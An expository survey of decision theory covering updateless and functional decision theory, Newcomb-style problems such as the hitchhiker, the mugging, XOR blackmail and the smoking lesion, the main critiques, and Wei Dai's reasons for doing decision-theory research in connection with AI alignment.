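| Copy 1 does | Copy 2 does | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The middle two policies tie for best, but the tie now does no harm, because both copies run through the same list and settle on the same policy. If they take the first of the two, each copy looks up its own number, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B. The revised theory is called UDT1.1. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states it formally. The algorithm first calculates the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs, without using its own input. It then returns the output that the best mapping assigns to that input, and never needs to calculate expected utility again.

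The older version could still succeed in this example if copy 1 somehow believed that A would lead to different choices and copy 2 believed the same about B. But the theory didn't specify where an agent's beliefs about the consequences of its outputs should come from, so it didn't guarantee that the copies would have these beliefs. The newer version only needs the copies to share a list and a way of breaking ties. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably had problems like this in mind when they wrote, in their footnote about several agents, that they would prefer to compare policies.

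### From which moment?

"Before observation" could mean before the driver stopped, before the agent left home that morning, or before she had learned anything at all. The best policy can depend on which of these is meant.

Soares and Fallenstein show this with a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code. Someone is going to copy the agent and have it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, since the copy will then be one too. If it can't rewrite itself until after the copying, CDT recommends leaving its code unchanged, since changing itself won't change the copy.

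So a CDT agent that adopts a fixed policy on Monday will do well when predictors examine it from Monday onwards, but badly when they examined it the week before. Soares and Fallenstein think this weakness could be expensive. In their *retro blackmail* case, a researcher has an AI agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million to switch it off. He is cautious, so he will release it only if the code convinces him that the agent will pay.

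Suppose the agent considers its policy after the theft and reasons causally. The researcher is studying the old code, which the agent can no longer affect, so the chance of an attack is a fixed number p. Refusing has an expected cost of $150 million × p, and paying has an expected cost of $100 million × p. The agent therefore settles on paying, and the researcher learns this from the code and attacks. If the agent instead evaluates the policies from the moment when the code was written, refusing leads to no attack and no loss, while paying loses $100 million.

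According to Soares and Fallenstein, no causal theory can get this right, even one that chooses policies, because the agent's present deliberation is causally separate from the researcher's copy. They think the agent has to take account of the logical connection between the two. Barnett disagrees and takes an earlier standpoint, locating the policy in the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. Here that is the original code, which is an ordinary cause of the researcher's prediction.

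This has an odd consequence, which Barnett illustrates with two stories about a professor and two graduate students. In the first, the professor writes a complete algorithm on a whiteboard and each student builds an agent that runs it. The whiteboard is a common cause of what both agents do, and they cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, the professor only tells the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm independently. These agents share no policy that either could influence, so on Barnett's account they should treat each other as strangers, even though they are as alike as the agents in the first story. A UDT agent would cooperate in both cases. Whether this counts against Barnett depends on whether similarity matters in itself or only a shared origin does.

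An agent who evaluates her policy from an earlier time usually also sets aside what she has learned since, but she could do one without the other. She could ask what her policy would have caused if she had held it since birth, while using everything she knows today. Or she could ask what policy she would have chosen if she had known nothing. Barnett attributes the distinction to Preston Greene and thinks Newcomb's problem calls only for the earlier time. Meacham also removes the information by using the agent's initial credences, and Barnett complains that Meacham gives little reason why an agent should care what she would have believed with no evidence.

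In one variant of the mugging, the mugger tossed his coin a century ago, and every schoolchild learns that it came up tails. An agent who ranks her policies using what she learned at school will refuse to pay, because she gives heads a probability of zero. Meacham's agent ranks hers without any evidence, so she gives heads a probability of a half and pays. But she also has to consider predictors who reward people for refusing muggers, and without evidence she can't tell whether they are more common than predictors who reward paying. The less evidence an agent uses to rank her policies, the more predictors her policy can influence, and the less she knows about what they will reward.

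A plan chosen from an earlier standpoint can also include acts that the agent may since have failed to perform. In Barnett's example, which he credits partly to the philosopher Hilary Greaves, a year's gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to him. If he preregistered last year, he gets $100 off, but he can't remember whether he did. The best plan from last year's standpoint was to preregister and then join, for a net gain of $50. If he follows the plan now and joins without having preregistered, he loses $50. If the probability that he preregistered is p, joining has an expected value of 100p − 50 dollars, so he should join only if p is at least a half.

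Barnett gets this answer by having the policy cover only the present decision and treating last year's decision as an unknown fact. That seems sensible, but it means the agent doesn't always do her part in the best plan available from the earliest standpoint. Someone also has to decide which of her acts belong to the policy and which to the circumstances.

### What the rule is for, and why anyone should obey it

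LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* explains the purpose of fixed-policy theories in terms of *dynamic consistency*. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if she would agree beforehand to do something and then refuse when the time comes, as CDT and EDT agents do with the mugger. She will pay for contracts, locks and drugs to control her later self, and will lose out when she can't get them, whereas a fixed-policy agent doesn't need them.

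A simple mathematical argument also supports the rule. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, an agent who chooses among all policies could always pick the policy of responding to each observation just as an updating agent would, while an updating agent can't always follow the policy she picks. Her policy therefore can't have a lower expected value, measured in advance, than the updating agent's. For someone designing an agent, or choosing habits for herself, this is close to decisive, since she is measuring in advance. A comment below Dai's post suggests that an AI should do what its creator would have wanted, as though the creator had written an enormous table with the best output for every input.

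But the person at her front door, with the driver waiting for his money, isn't designing anything. She can grant that paying was the best policy to have and still ask why she should follow it now, when she is already home and would save $1,000 by refusing. The mathematical argument doesn't answer this question, because success in it is measured from a standpoint she no longer occupies. Ralph Wedgwood opens *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem* with the wizard's remark to Frodo that nobody gets to choose the times they live in, only "what to do with the time that is given us". Barnett quotes it as a statement of this objection. The objection gets harder to dismiss the more the agent loses by keeping to the policy, and in a case called Bomb she loses her life.

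Bermúdez raised a similar difficulty about the man at the bar. The man's preferences change during the evening, so his earlier self is asking him to serve wants he no longer has, while the hitchhiker wants the same things throughout and only her information changes. A fixed-policy theorist can therefore say that nobody is imposing foreign desires on her. But people normally think that a better-informed judgement should overrule a worse-informed one, and at her door the hitchhiker knows everything she knew in the desert, plus the fact that she got home.

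Barnett answers more directly that choosing an act already amounts to choosing a policy. A policy is a list of acts for different problems, so if the agent is free to pay or refuse, she is free to be the kind of person who pays or the kind who refuses. She can't refuse just this once and remain a payer. Barnett admits that a supporter of CDT could agree with this and still think the effects of being a payer have no bearing on the decision. James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, says roughly this about Newcomb's problem. The agent may wish she had the options of someone who takes one box, but she doesn't have them. The two sides agree about what causes what but disagree about which effects the agent should count as her own doing.

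### A theory of commitment

According to a 2026 proposal, people who recommend paying in the hitchhiker and mugging cases have been wrong to present this as decision theory. To avoid the dispute, they should call it *commitment theory* and leave the question of which acts are rational to decision theorists.

The proposal starts from a case of blackmail. A near-perfect predictor threatens to publish something embarrassing about a man unless he pays $100. The predictor loses a little by making the threat, so he makes it only if he expects payment. Everyone agrees that the man would do well to commit himself in advance to refusing. But he can't foresee every situation of this sort, so the proposal is that he make a single "great commitment", as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed himself to. Commitment theorists would then study what this covers and use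 the technical work on UDT to make it precise.

When the driver asks for his fare, someone who has made the commitment can admit that she would rather keep the money and that paying, considered by itself, is irrational. She pays out of something like loyalty to her past self, who decided to pay before going into the desert. The author compares this to telling oneself at night to get up early, which sometimes works even when one doesn't feel like it in the morning.

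Anyone who gives this reply concedes most of the objection. They no longer claim that the later self has a reason to obey, in the decision theorist's sense, only that the earlier self can arrange things so that she will. A causal decision theorist could accept that without changing any of her views. MacAskill's global CDT leads to similar advice about dispositions, but the author thinks it falls short because dispositions are rough approximations that may not cover situations nobody anticipated, whereas a committed agent works out in each situation what she should have committed herself to.

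The proposal's central claim is that it must be good to commit oneself to whatever it would have been good to commit oneself to. This is supposed to be a tautology, but whether a commitment is good depends on when one makes it, so the problem about the standpoint returns. Suppose a woman first hears of commitment theory after the mugger's coin has landed tails. It would have been good for her to make the commitment before the toss. Making it now, in a form that covers this toss, costs her $100 and, as she now judges it, gains her nothing. She might sensibly commit herself for all *future* tosses and keep her money today. To get her to pay today, the theorist has to say that she should act on a commitment she never made, which is the same claim about rationality as before.

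There is a similar gap for predictions made before the commitment. The author answers that this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has modelled them closely enough to predict whether they would make the commitment. That is probably true of people, but it is a less safe assumption about a program whose original code someone else had, as in the retro blackmail case.

The author also has reservations. The proposal covers only whether to update, so someone who accepts it still needs a theory of what would happen if she acted differently, for example when she faces an agent who is similar to her but not identical. Whether anyone could keep the commitment with her life at stake is a question for psychology. The author ultimately doesn't prefer this framing, because it makes the recommendations easier to accept by setting aside awkward questions, such as whether a choice can settle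 what a predictor did in the past and whether the world in which the coin came up heads should count for anything. The author thinks that nobody can avoid those questions indefinitely, and that the LessWrong writers who tried to answer them were closer to the truth.

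## Functional decision theory and its claim to improve on CDT and EDT

Functional decision theory is the best-known attempt to explain how a choice could determine what a predictor did in the past. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She should ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" A predictor who worked out her choice yesterday was computing the same function. The choice and the forecast therefore agree for the same reason that two people who do the same sum get the same answer, and no signal has to travel back in time.

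### Subjunctive dependence

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but both would be different if the sum had a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on its output. They count causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe copies down what one calculator shows, her note depends causally on the display, and it would also be different if the sum had a different answer.

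A coincidental similarity between two calculators isn't subjunctive dependence. Both may happen to be pink, but if the scribe had bought a green one, the other would still be pink. Subjunctive dependence also doesn't require a common origin. Most calculators on Earth share some history, but aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves could build one that also showed 7336.

The distinction is supposed to separate Newcomb's predictor from the gene in Nozick's example of the scholar. The predictor works out what the agent will choose, perhaps with a few mistakes, while the gene doesn't work out anything.

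### From the principle to a formula

All three theories assign an expected utility to each act, but they disagree about what the agent should imagine when she considers one. If she has observed x and is considering act a, the formulas are:

EDT: value of a = E(V | observation = x, act = a)

CDT: value of a = E(V | observation = x, do(act = a))

FDT: value of a = E(V | do(F(x) = a))

V is the utility she ends up with, E is the average of V, weighted by her probabilities, and F is her decision function. The "do" works as it did in Barnett's formula. A CDT agent imagines setting her act and traces its effects, whereas an FDT agent imagines setting the output of her decision function. The FDT agent's map of what depends on what includes causal links, but it also connects the function to everything that computes it.

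The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how this works. An agent and her exact psychological copy sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know they reason the same way.

A CDT agent holds her twin's choice fixed when she imagines changing her own. Defecting then earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000.

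An FDT agent first supposes that her function outputs "cooperate". She then looks for everything that computes that function and finds her own head and her twin's, so in the situation she is imagining, both of them cooperate. She holds fixed everything that doesn't depend on the function and calculates that she would get $1,000,000. If she instead supposes that the function outputs "defect", both of them defect and she gets $1,000. The function therefore returns "cooperate".

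If there were a 1% chance that an accident made the twin do the opposite, the expected payoff would be $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. The figures are the same in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's model of the agent takes the place of the twin. An EDT agent gets the same figures and also cooperates, because her cooperating would be evidence that her twin cooperates.

The agent might be tempted to defect if she is almost sure that her twin will cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the same temptation in Newcomb's problem. They answer that she is almost sure of her twin's cooperation only because she is almost sure that her own decision function will return "cooperate". To imagine herself defecting, she has to imagine the function returning "defect", in which case her twin defects too.

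### Observations as inputs

In the formulas for CDT and EDT, the agent takes her observation as given. In FDT's formula, the observation appears only as an input to her decision function. It determines which of the function's outputs she is choosing, but she doesn't rule out the possibilities in which she would have seen something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if they predict that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full. The agent sees the million. CDT and EDT agents treat the full box as settled, compare $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for box B alone, and take both.

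An FDT agent is choosing F(full), the output of her function when the input is a full box. If she saw an empty one, she would take both boxes, since leaving the $1,000 would gain her nothing. Her options are therefore worth:

F(full) = one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

F(full) = both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The second term in each line covers the cases in which she sees an empty box, and she includes it even though she is looking at a full one. She takes only box B. The same reasoning leads her to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, where her calculation uses the same figures as it would if she were choosing a policy in advance.

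### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT earns more utility than CDT in Newcomb's problem, more than EDT in the smoking lesion problem, and more than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. They compare the theories as follows:

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
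| Hitchhiker, once home | Refuse to pay | Refuse to pay | Pay |

The smoking lesion problem, which Barnett also uses, comes from Skyrms. The lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Smoking doesn't cause the cancer, and 1% of people without the lesion get it too. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and surviving is worth $1,000,000. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same values as in Newcomb's problem. So a simple EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking can't give her the lesion.

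Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent couldn't consistently smoke and take one box, because in both problems something beyond her control has already settled whether she gets the million, and she decides only whether to take a sure $1,000. In 2010 Yudkowsky replied that even a CDT agent treats the problems differently, since she would gladly commit in advance to taking one box but would see no point in committing not to smoke. FDT distinguishes the problems without any commitment. An FDT agent takes one box because the predictor computes her decision function, and she smokes because whether she gets cancer doesn't depend on that function.

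Defenders of EDT think their agent can smoke too. In Ellery Eells's 1984 argument, the lesion works by making people want to smoke, and the agent can notice this desire, or "tickle", before she decides. If she infers from it that she has the lesion, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so her chance of cancer is 99% whether or not she smokes. She therefore smokes for the extra $1,000.

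Yudkowsky and Soares concede most of this. The problem works only if the agent doesn't know her own desires and lives among people who decide differently from her. In their formal version, she doesn't know whether she values smoking at $1,000 or at −$1. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. They call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it, which makes it an awkward choice for one of the three results in their abstract.

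Some people like EDT because it recommends taking one box, and the tickle defence is a problem for them. If an agent knows her own inclinations well enough, she may learn nothing about the prediction from her act, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes. Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also worked, discusses this in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation that Rob Bensinger posted in 2021. He says that an EDT agent will learn to take one box if the predictor knows her act better than she does, and both boxes otherwise.

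### Too many correlations or too few

The charge against EDT therefore needs a better example, and Yudkowsky and Soares use one called XOR blackmail. An agent's house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether it does, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. She receives the letter.

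An EDT agent reasons that if she pays, the house must be clean and she loses $1,000, and if she refuses, it must have termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays, however well she understands how she makes decisions. An FDT agent chooses what her decision procedure outputs when its input is the letter. If the chance of termites is 1%, paying has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, because people who pay get the letter whenever their house is clean. Refusing has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so the FDT agent refuses. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying can't get rid of termites.

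Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT agents respect too many correlations, including ones with no mechanism to sustain them. But the case may show only that this agent shouldn't have updated on the letter. If an EDT agent evaluated her policy before the letter came, she would calculate the same expected losses, $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, and would refuse. Scott Garrabrant, Demski's colleague, says in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that it is hard to construct a case where EDT and CDT differ if neither updates.

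Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT agents respect too few correlations. Their example is a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death perfectly predicts where the man will be. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and surviving would be worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent accepts that Death will find him in either city, so he stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

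A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed while he imagines changing his own, so he prefers to flee when he expects to stay and to stay when he expects to flee. On Joyce's solution, he deliberates until the two cities look equally good, which happens when he thinks he is 50.05% likely to stay. Each city is then worth $499,500 by CDT's formula, although he knows he will die in either. If someone offered him, for $1, a random coin that Death can't predict, letting it decide would give him a 50% chance of living. By CDT's formula, this option is also worth $499,500 before the $1 fee, so he would refuse the offer.

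Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks most causal decision theorists would deny that CDT goes wrong in a case like this one, and that defenders of EDT such as Arif Ahmed would likewise deny that EDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares offer FDT as an alternative for people who find both older theories unacceptable, but many specialists find one of them acceptable.

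### FDT and fixed-policy theories

FDT gives the same advice about the hitchhiker as fixed-policy theories do, but it is not one of them as the paper's formula defines it. A fixed-policy agent chooses a whole policy, while an FDT agent chooses only F(x), her act after what she has seen, and treats what she would do after other observations as facts she may be unsure about. This difference would disappear in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, which compares policies.

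In Dai's example, two numbered copies need to choose differently. Copy 1 chooses the output F(1) and copy 2 chooses F(2). Since setting one output doesn't set the other, FDT has the same trouble with ties as the first version of UDT.

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* raises a related problem about games in which players learn their roles only after someone has copied the agent. For example, a coin toss makes one copy the giver and the other the receiver, and the giver can pay $10 for the receiver to get $100. Before the toss, the agent wants both copies to follow the rule "pay if you are the giver", which has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 for each. After the toss, the giver is choosing F(giver), which the other copy isn't computing. If she treats it as settled that she is the giver, paying only loses her $10. The post concludes that an agent who expected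 such a game would convert to UDT rather than FDT. Its author later added that this applies to the formula in the paper but not necessarily to the version that chooses whole policies.

The theories also disagree about what depends on the agent's choice. Barnett counts only causal dependence, so an agent should treat an independently written copy of her algorithm as a stranger. An FDT agent would cooperate with the copy because it computes the same function she does. But the two theories agree on the three problems that Yudkowsky and Soares use to promote FDT. Barnett's agent also takes one box, smokes and pays the driver, for reasons that involve only ordinary causes. So these three results alone don't show that a theory needs subjunctive dependence.

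Under FDT, the date of a prediction doesn't matter as long as the predictor worked out the agent's function, even if that happened a century before the agent was born. In Barnett's theory, a policy can influence only what comes after the earliest physical thing that embodies it.

Schwarz tests influence before birth with a case he calls *Procreation*. A woman knows that having children would make her miserable. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT's function returned "no children", she would probably not exist. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to her, a life with children 20, and never existing 0. Suppose also that she is 90% sure her father followed FDT, and that he would have had her if he didn't. Then "children" is worth 20 and "no children" is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so an FDT agent has children. Schwarz finds this even stranger than FDT's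 other recommendations, since the woman already exists. Barnett's agent would stay childless, because no policy of hers can have influenced her father.

A reader objected that Schwarz's story contradicts itself if every ancestor was certain to reason the same way, because none of them would have had a reason to start the family. Schwarz answered that he meant a version in which the father's choice was only likely to match.

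### Garrabrant's grid and the dispute over the name

In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Garrabrant sorts decision theories by three yes-or-no differences. An agent may think of herself as an algorithm that can run in several places, or as a single physical object. She may compare her options by counterfactuals, as in CDT, or by conditional probabilities, as in EDT. She may or may not update on what she observes. The table classifies five theories this way, including *timeless decision theory* (TDT), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010.

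| Theory | What the agent takes herself to be | How she compares options | Does she update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Physical object | Counterfactuals | Yes |
| EDT | Physical object | Conditionals | Yes |
| TDT | Algorithm | Counterfactuals | Yes |
| FDT, by the paper's formula | Algorithm | Counterfactuals | No |
| UDT, as Dai prefers it | Algorithm | Conditionals | No |

Garrabrant thinks the FDT paper is mainly an argument for identifying with one's algorithm. He says most people at MIRI and on LessWrong also favour not updating, but they disagree about counterfactuals and conditionals. He is partly drawn to the view that an ideal reasoner would use conditionals and that counterfactuals help imperfect reasoners avoid disaster.

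Demski would divide the algorithm side into the idea that an agent chooses an act for all her copies and the idea that she chooses a policy. Someone who understands only the idea about copies can take one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem but get confused when the boxes are transparent, because the predictor is then responding to what she *would* do if she saw a full box. Like Preston Greene, he separates choosing a policy from refusing to update, and he offers counterfactual mugging as the case that distinguishes them.

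The participants couldn't agree on how FDT relates to UDT and TDT. Bensinger says that Yudkowsky and Soares meant the name to cover theories like UDT and to exclude TDT. In *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, he explains that "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on and had come to mean many different things. Demski says that FDT may or may not update, and that a version which updates is basically TDT. Soares recalls that Dai declined to be a co-author partly because he disliked the paper's focus on causal-style diagrams. Dai hoped to get the same results from conditional probabilities over logical facts.

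The formula supports Bensinger on updating. When the mugger asks for $100, an FDT agent chooses F(tails) while still giving heads a probability of one half, so she pays. A TDT agent updates on the coin having landed tails and refuses. But FDT looks more like TDT in how it represents a choice, since in both theories the agent intervenes on a diagram at the node representing her algorithm's output.

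### Supposing that a function had a different output

A function's output is mathematically necessary. If an FDT agent's function returns "one box", then it is as impossible for it to return "both boxes" as it is for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a *counterpossible*. An FDT agent has to evaluate at least one counterpossible to compare two options, because its function can return only one of them.

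Schwarz doubts that anyone knows how to evaluate these conditionals. Mathematicians reason from false suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from an impossibility. By that standard, if FDT returned "both boxes", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

He also argues that the agent's probabilities become incoherent. While she imagines her function returning something else, she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which logically rules out what she is imagining. Her probabilities therefore break the laws of probability. MacAskill mentions a similar argument in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that FDT could use a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference and belief. Schwarz thinks it can't, because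 the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory* makes a milder criticism. It argues that logicians can model impossible suppositions, but that FDT doesn't specify what else changes when a function's output changes. For example, if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, one could subtract 1048 from both sides and conclude that 6288 doesn't equal itself. Or one could suppose that addition follows a different rule in some cases, which would leave most of arithmetic unchanged.

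Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function returned something else, and people seem to answer these fairly well. The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect because they don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who is almost certain that her function returns "one box" and must still imagine that it doesn't.

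They add that CDT agents do something just as odd, because a CDT agent who imagines taking one box holds her decision function fixed at "both boxes" and imagines her body doing something else. Schwarz denies this. He imagines a situation in which her function returns "one box" and the boxes contain what they actually contain, and nothing about that situation is impossible.

Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't use an ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here". Yudkowsky and Soares considered something similar, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different function. They rejected it because the predictor studied the function she actually has, so she would still have to imagine how a forecast about that function could have come out differently. This objection seems to fail when the predictor examined her in person, because if she had been a different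 kind of agent, the predictor would have examined a different kind of agent. Barnett's theory relies on this. The supposition doesn't help with a twin who arrived at the same algorithm independently, since the twin would be the same even if she were different.

### When two systems compute the same function

A predictor rarely runs an exact copy of anyone's mind. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger, argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT therefore has no answer even in Newcomb's problem. The predictor presumably runs a different algorithm whose results usually match those of the agent's. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether the predictor's algorithm would return something else if the agent's did.

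The correlation between the two outputs can't settle this question for FDT. Suppose the predictor only checks for a gene that is common among people who take both boxes. Learning that an agent's function returns "one box" would be good evidence that she lacks the gene, but FDT is supposed to ignore evidence of that kind. Counting only correlations with other *algorithms* doesn't help either, because an algorithm might check people for a lesion, damage the health of those who have it and make them more likely to smoke.

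Even the simpler question of whether two systems run the same algorithm is hard to settle. Bentham's Bulldog quotes MacAskill's example of a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. It computes the same function as ours if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, and a different function if they use it as we do. MacAskill concludes that the physical facts don't settle which function it computes. If any way of matching up inputs and outputs is good enough, some part of the US economy might happen to run FDT, and the agent would then have to consider how her choice affects the economy.

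A commenter on the post replies that the philosopher David Chalmers has already given a test for whether a physical system implements an algorithm, and that by this test the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels. An agent also may not need a general test. If she can prove that translating a program into another notation never changes what it does, she can infer the output of a translated copy from her own.

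These replies work best for exact copies and translations. People who merely resemble the agent are a harder case. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Nick Beckstead asks how many other votes a voter should count as following hers. Demski would ask how strongly her decision correlates with theirs after she sets aside some of what she knows. He calls this the EDT answer and describes the choice of what to set aside as ad hoc.

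Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't yet say how an agent should work out what depends on her decision function, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. CDT has a similar difficulty, because it needs a map of causes and philosophers still argue about what a cause is. But experimenters can discover causes by changing one thing and watching another, whereas nobody can change the output of a function.

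### FDT as program search

A 2026 proposal avoids counterpossibles by treating the decision problem as a computer program that takes a policy as its input. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the program runs the policy once for the agent and once for her twin, then returns the agent's payoff. The agent runs the program with each available policy and picks the one with the highest return. If the payoff is 10 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection, she cooperates. In Newcomb's problem, the program runs the policy once to determine how the boxes are filled and again to make the agent's choice. The agent never has to imagine a function returning something it doesn't return, because each policy is a different function with its own output.

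According to the proposal, the disagreement with CDT comes from one extra step in the program. After the predictor has filled the boxes, a CDT agent imagines something overriding her policy's choice. If that could happen without the predictor foreseeing it, say because a cosmic ray struck her hardware, she would be right to take both boxes. An FDT agent instead sees her decision as the output of her policy, which the predictor has already run.

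This version ranks whole policies in advance, so it is a fixed-policy theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it in their footnotes. The objection about similar algorithms still applies, because the programmer has to specify every place where the agent's policy runs. This is easy for an exact twin, but harder for a driver in the desert who reads the traveller's face. The programmer has to decide how much the driver's judgement depends on what the traveller would do when she gets home, and write that into the code before the search over policies can begin.

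## Wei Dai's list: research as a way to understand rationality

Wei Dai, whose UDT is one of FDT's forerunners, doubts that people will finish a theory of this kind in the foreseeable future but thinks the research is worth doing anyway. He gave his reasons in a short 2019 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on getting AI systems to do what people want. MIRI's *August 2019 Newsletter* (2019) listed the post. Dai was speaking only for himself and wanted to prevent misunderstandings about his interest in the subject.

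### What the research is for

One use of research in decision theory is to learn about the nature of rationality and of philosophy. Dai wants to know whether "realism about rationality" is true. This is roughly the view that good reasoning has exact principles for people to discover, as physics has exact laws. He also wants to know whether anyone can make real progress in decision theory and, if so, what mental processes they use. He hopes the answers will help with ethics and with *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and how people solve philosophical problems.

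UDT's history gives a small example. Dai had no formal definition of a mistake in a decision theory when he called the failure of his two numbered copies a bug, yet it is easy to see that he was right. But people disagree about whether refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging is a mistake. Working out how we recognise the first mistake, and why we disagree about the second case, would be metaphilosophy.

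Dai also thinks the research can help people understand how flawed decision procedures might cause AI systems to fail. In a later discussion he gave the example of an AI that simulates another agent for too long. Suppose two systems must divide $10 and get nothing unless they agree. One simulates the other to find out what it will accept. If the other system knows this, it can commit to refusing anything under $9. The simulation then reveals the commitment, and the system that ran it does best to accept $1. It would have been in a stronger position if it had simulated the other system less closely. Researchers use the term *commitment race* for a contest in which each side tries to commit first, and nobody has a general solution to it.

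Dai's list also includes progress on old and new puzzles, including free will, anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty. Anthropic reasoning concerns what an observer should infer from the fact that she exists and finds herself where she does. Logical uncertainty concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that one hasn't yet proved or refuted. It arises in FDT whenever an agent doesn't yet know what her own function will return.

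Finally, Dai thinks decision theory can give human rationality a firmer foundation. For example, the hitchhiker, once she is home, might want to know whether she has a reason to pay or only a habit of keeping her word.

Wei Dai also said that the research isn't meant to find the correct decision theory so that somebody can program it into an AI, or to produce safety arguments showing that an AI is free of decision-theoretic flaws.

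### Flaws that nobody can rule out

Dai disclaims these aims because he expects any decision theory that people devise to have flaws. Other agents might exploit it, or it might bargain or cooperate badly, perhaps by making the necessary commitments too slowly. He therefore thinks it would be dangerous to use a superhuman amount of computation to carry out any particular theory. He thinks the computation should first go into philosophy, including the search for better decision theories, until that work gives a reason to start acting on one.

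One commenter objected that people can't trust an AI to remove its own flaws unless they can first check it for flaws. He could imagine building an exploitable system that would repair itself within a hundred years and probably wouldn't be exploited in the meantime. But he saw no proof that checking was impossible, so he didn't understand why Dai had given up on it.

Dai answered that nobody has a formal definition of a decision-theoretic flaw, and that if somebody wrote one, the definition might be flawed too. Researchers can only keep searching the system, or the definition, for anything they would recognise as a mistake, and they can never be certain they have found everything.

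This seems to apply equally to metaphilosophy, since a system's way of doing philosophy could also have flaws that nobody has noticed. Dai replies using the idea of a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points that lead to the same end, much as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. He guesses that correct metaphilosophy has a bigger basin than correct decision theory. An agent that starts with a roughly adequate way of doing philosophy might notice its mistakes and improve, while an agent that starts with a bad decision theory might not. He thinks people clearly don't have a decision theory that would correct itself this way, but plausibly do have such a metaphilosophy.

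The part about decision theory has some support, since a CDT agent that rewrites its own code stays vulnerable to anyone who examined it earlier. The part about metaphilosophy is harder to support, because philosophers are still divided over Newcomb's problem after more than fifty years of argument. This suggests that they aren't converging on the same view, or are converging very slowly.

There may also be no correct metaphilosophy. DiGiovanni thinks this would make work on metaphilosophy more important, because people couldn't simply delegate it to AIs. If some questions have no right answers, people need to decide which approaches to them they endorse before handing them to agents smarter than themselves.

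### Solving the problem one level up

Another objection to Dai is that if people could build an AI that reliably found and fixed the flaws in its decision theory, they would in effect have solved decision theory. So he seems to be recommending what he says people can't do.

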